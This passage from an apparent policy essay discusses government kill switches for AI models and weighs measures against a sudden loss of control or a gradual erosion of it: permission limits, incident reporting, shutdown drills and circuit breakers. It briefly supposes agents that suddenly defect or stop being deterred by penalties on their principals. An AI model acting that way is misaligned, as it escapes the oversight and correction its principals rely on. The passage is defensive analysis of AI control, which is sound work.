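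However, if most orders turned out to be unnecessary, companies would fight them in court and officials would hesitate to issue the next one. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government could now switch off an American model every time someone finds a vulnerability. Stix and colleagues warn that "crying wolf" over minor incidents could make people sceptical of loss of control in general. Suspicion of political motives makes this worse. The Pentagon had already been in a public dispute with Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

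Clear triggers and published reasons would help preserve credibility. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who may use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use is justified. Rasser's range of responses also helps, because officials who can require a software fix or restrict a single capability have less reason to order a complete shutdown.

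### What is worth doing on either path?

Regulators can choose between measures without knowing which path is more likely. Suppose they can fund only one of two measures. The first reduces the expected harm from a sudden break by 40% but does nothing about gradual erosion, and the second reduces the expected harm from both by 25%. If the two paths would be equally harmful, the first is better only if a sudden break accounts for more than 62.5% of the risk (0.25 ÷ 0.40).

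Limits on agents' permissions are the clearest example of a measure that helps on both paths. They restrict what an agent can do if it suddenly defects, and they slow the growth of dependence if somebody reviews them regularly. Linking agents to the people or organisations they act for helps an authority know whom to call during an attack and whom to penalise afterwards. Reports of incidents and near misses, including in tests, can reveal both a dangerous new ability and a slow rise in violations.

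Regular shutdown drills and staff who can work without agents are also worth their cost. They preserve the skills that gradual erosion would destroy, and they make it less disruptive to shut agents down in an emergency. Automatic circuit breakers are worthwhile too, as long as each affects only a single company or service and people can quickly reverse it.

The usefulness of other measures depends more on the path. A ban on large training runs is expensive and hard to justify if the main danger is an overworked inspectorate. Punishing violators in a fixed order can restore compliance in a market, but it won't stop an agent that is no longer deterred by a penalty on its principal. Shutting down national infrastructure makes sense only against a sudden and extreme threat, so governments should prepare for a shutdown but not let routine incidents trigger one.
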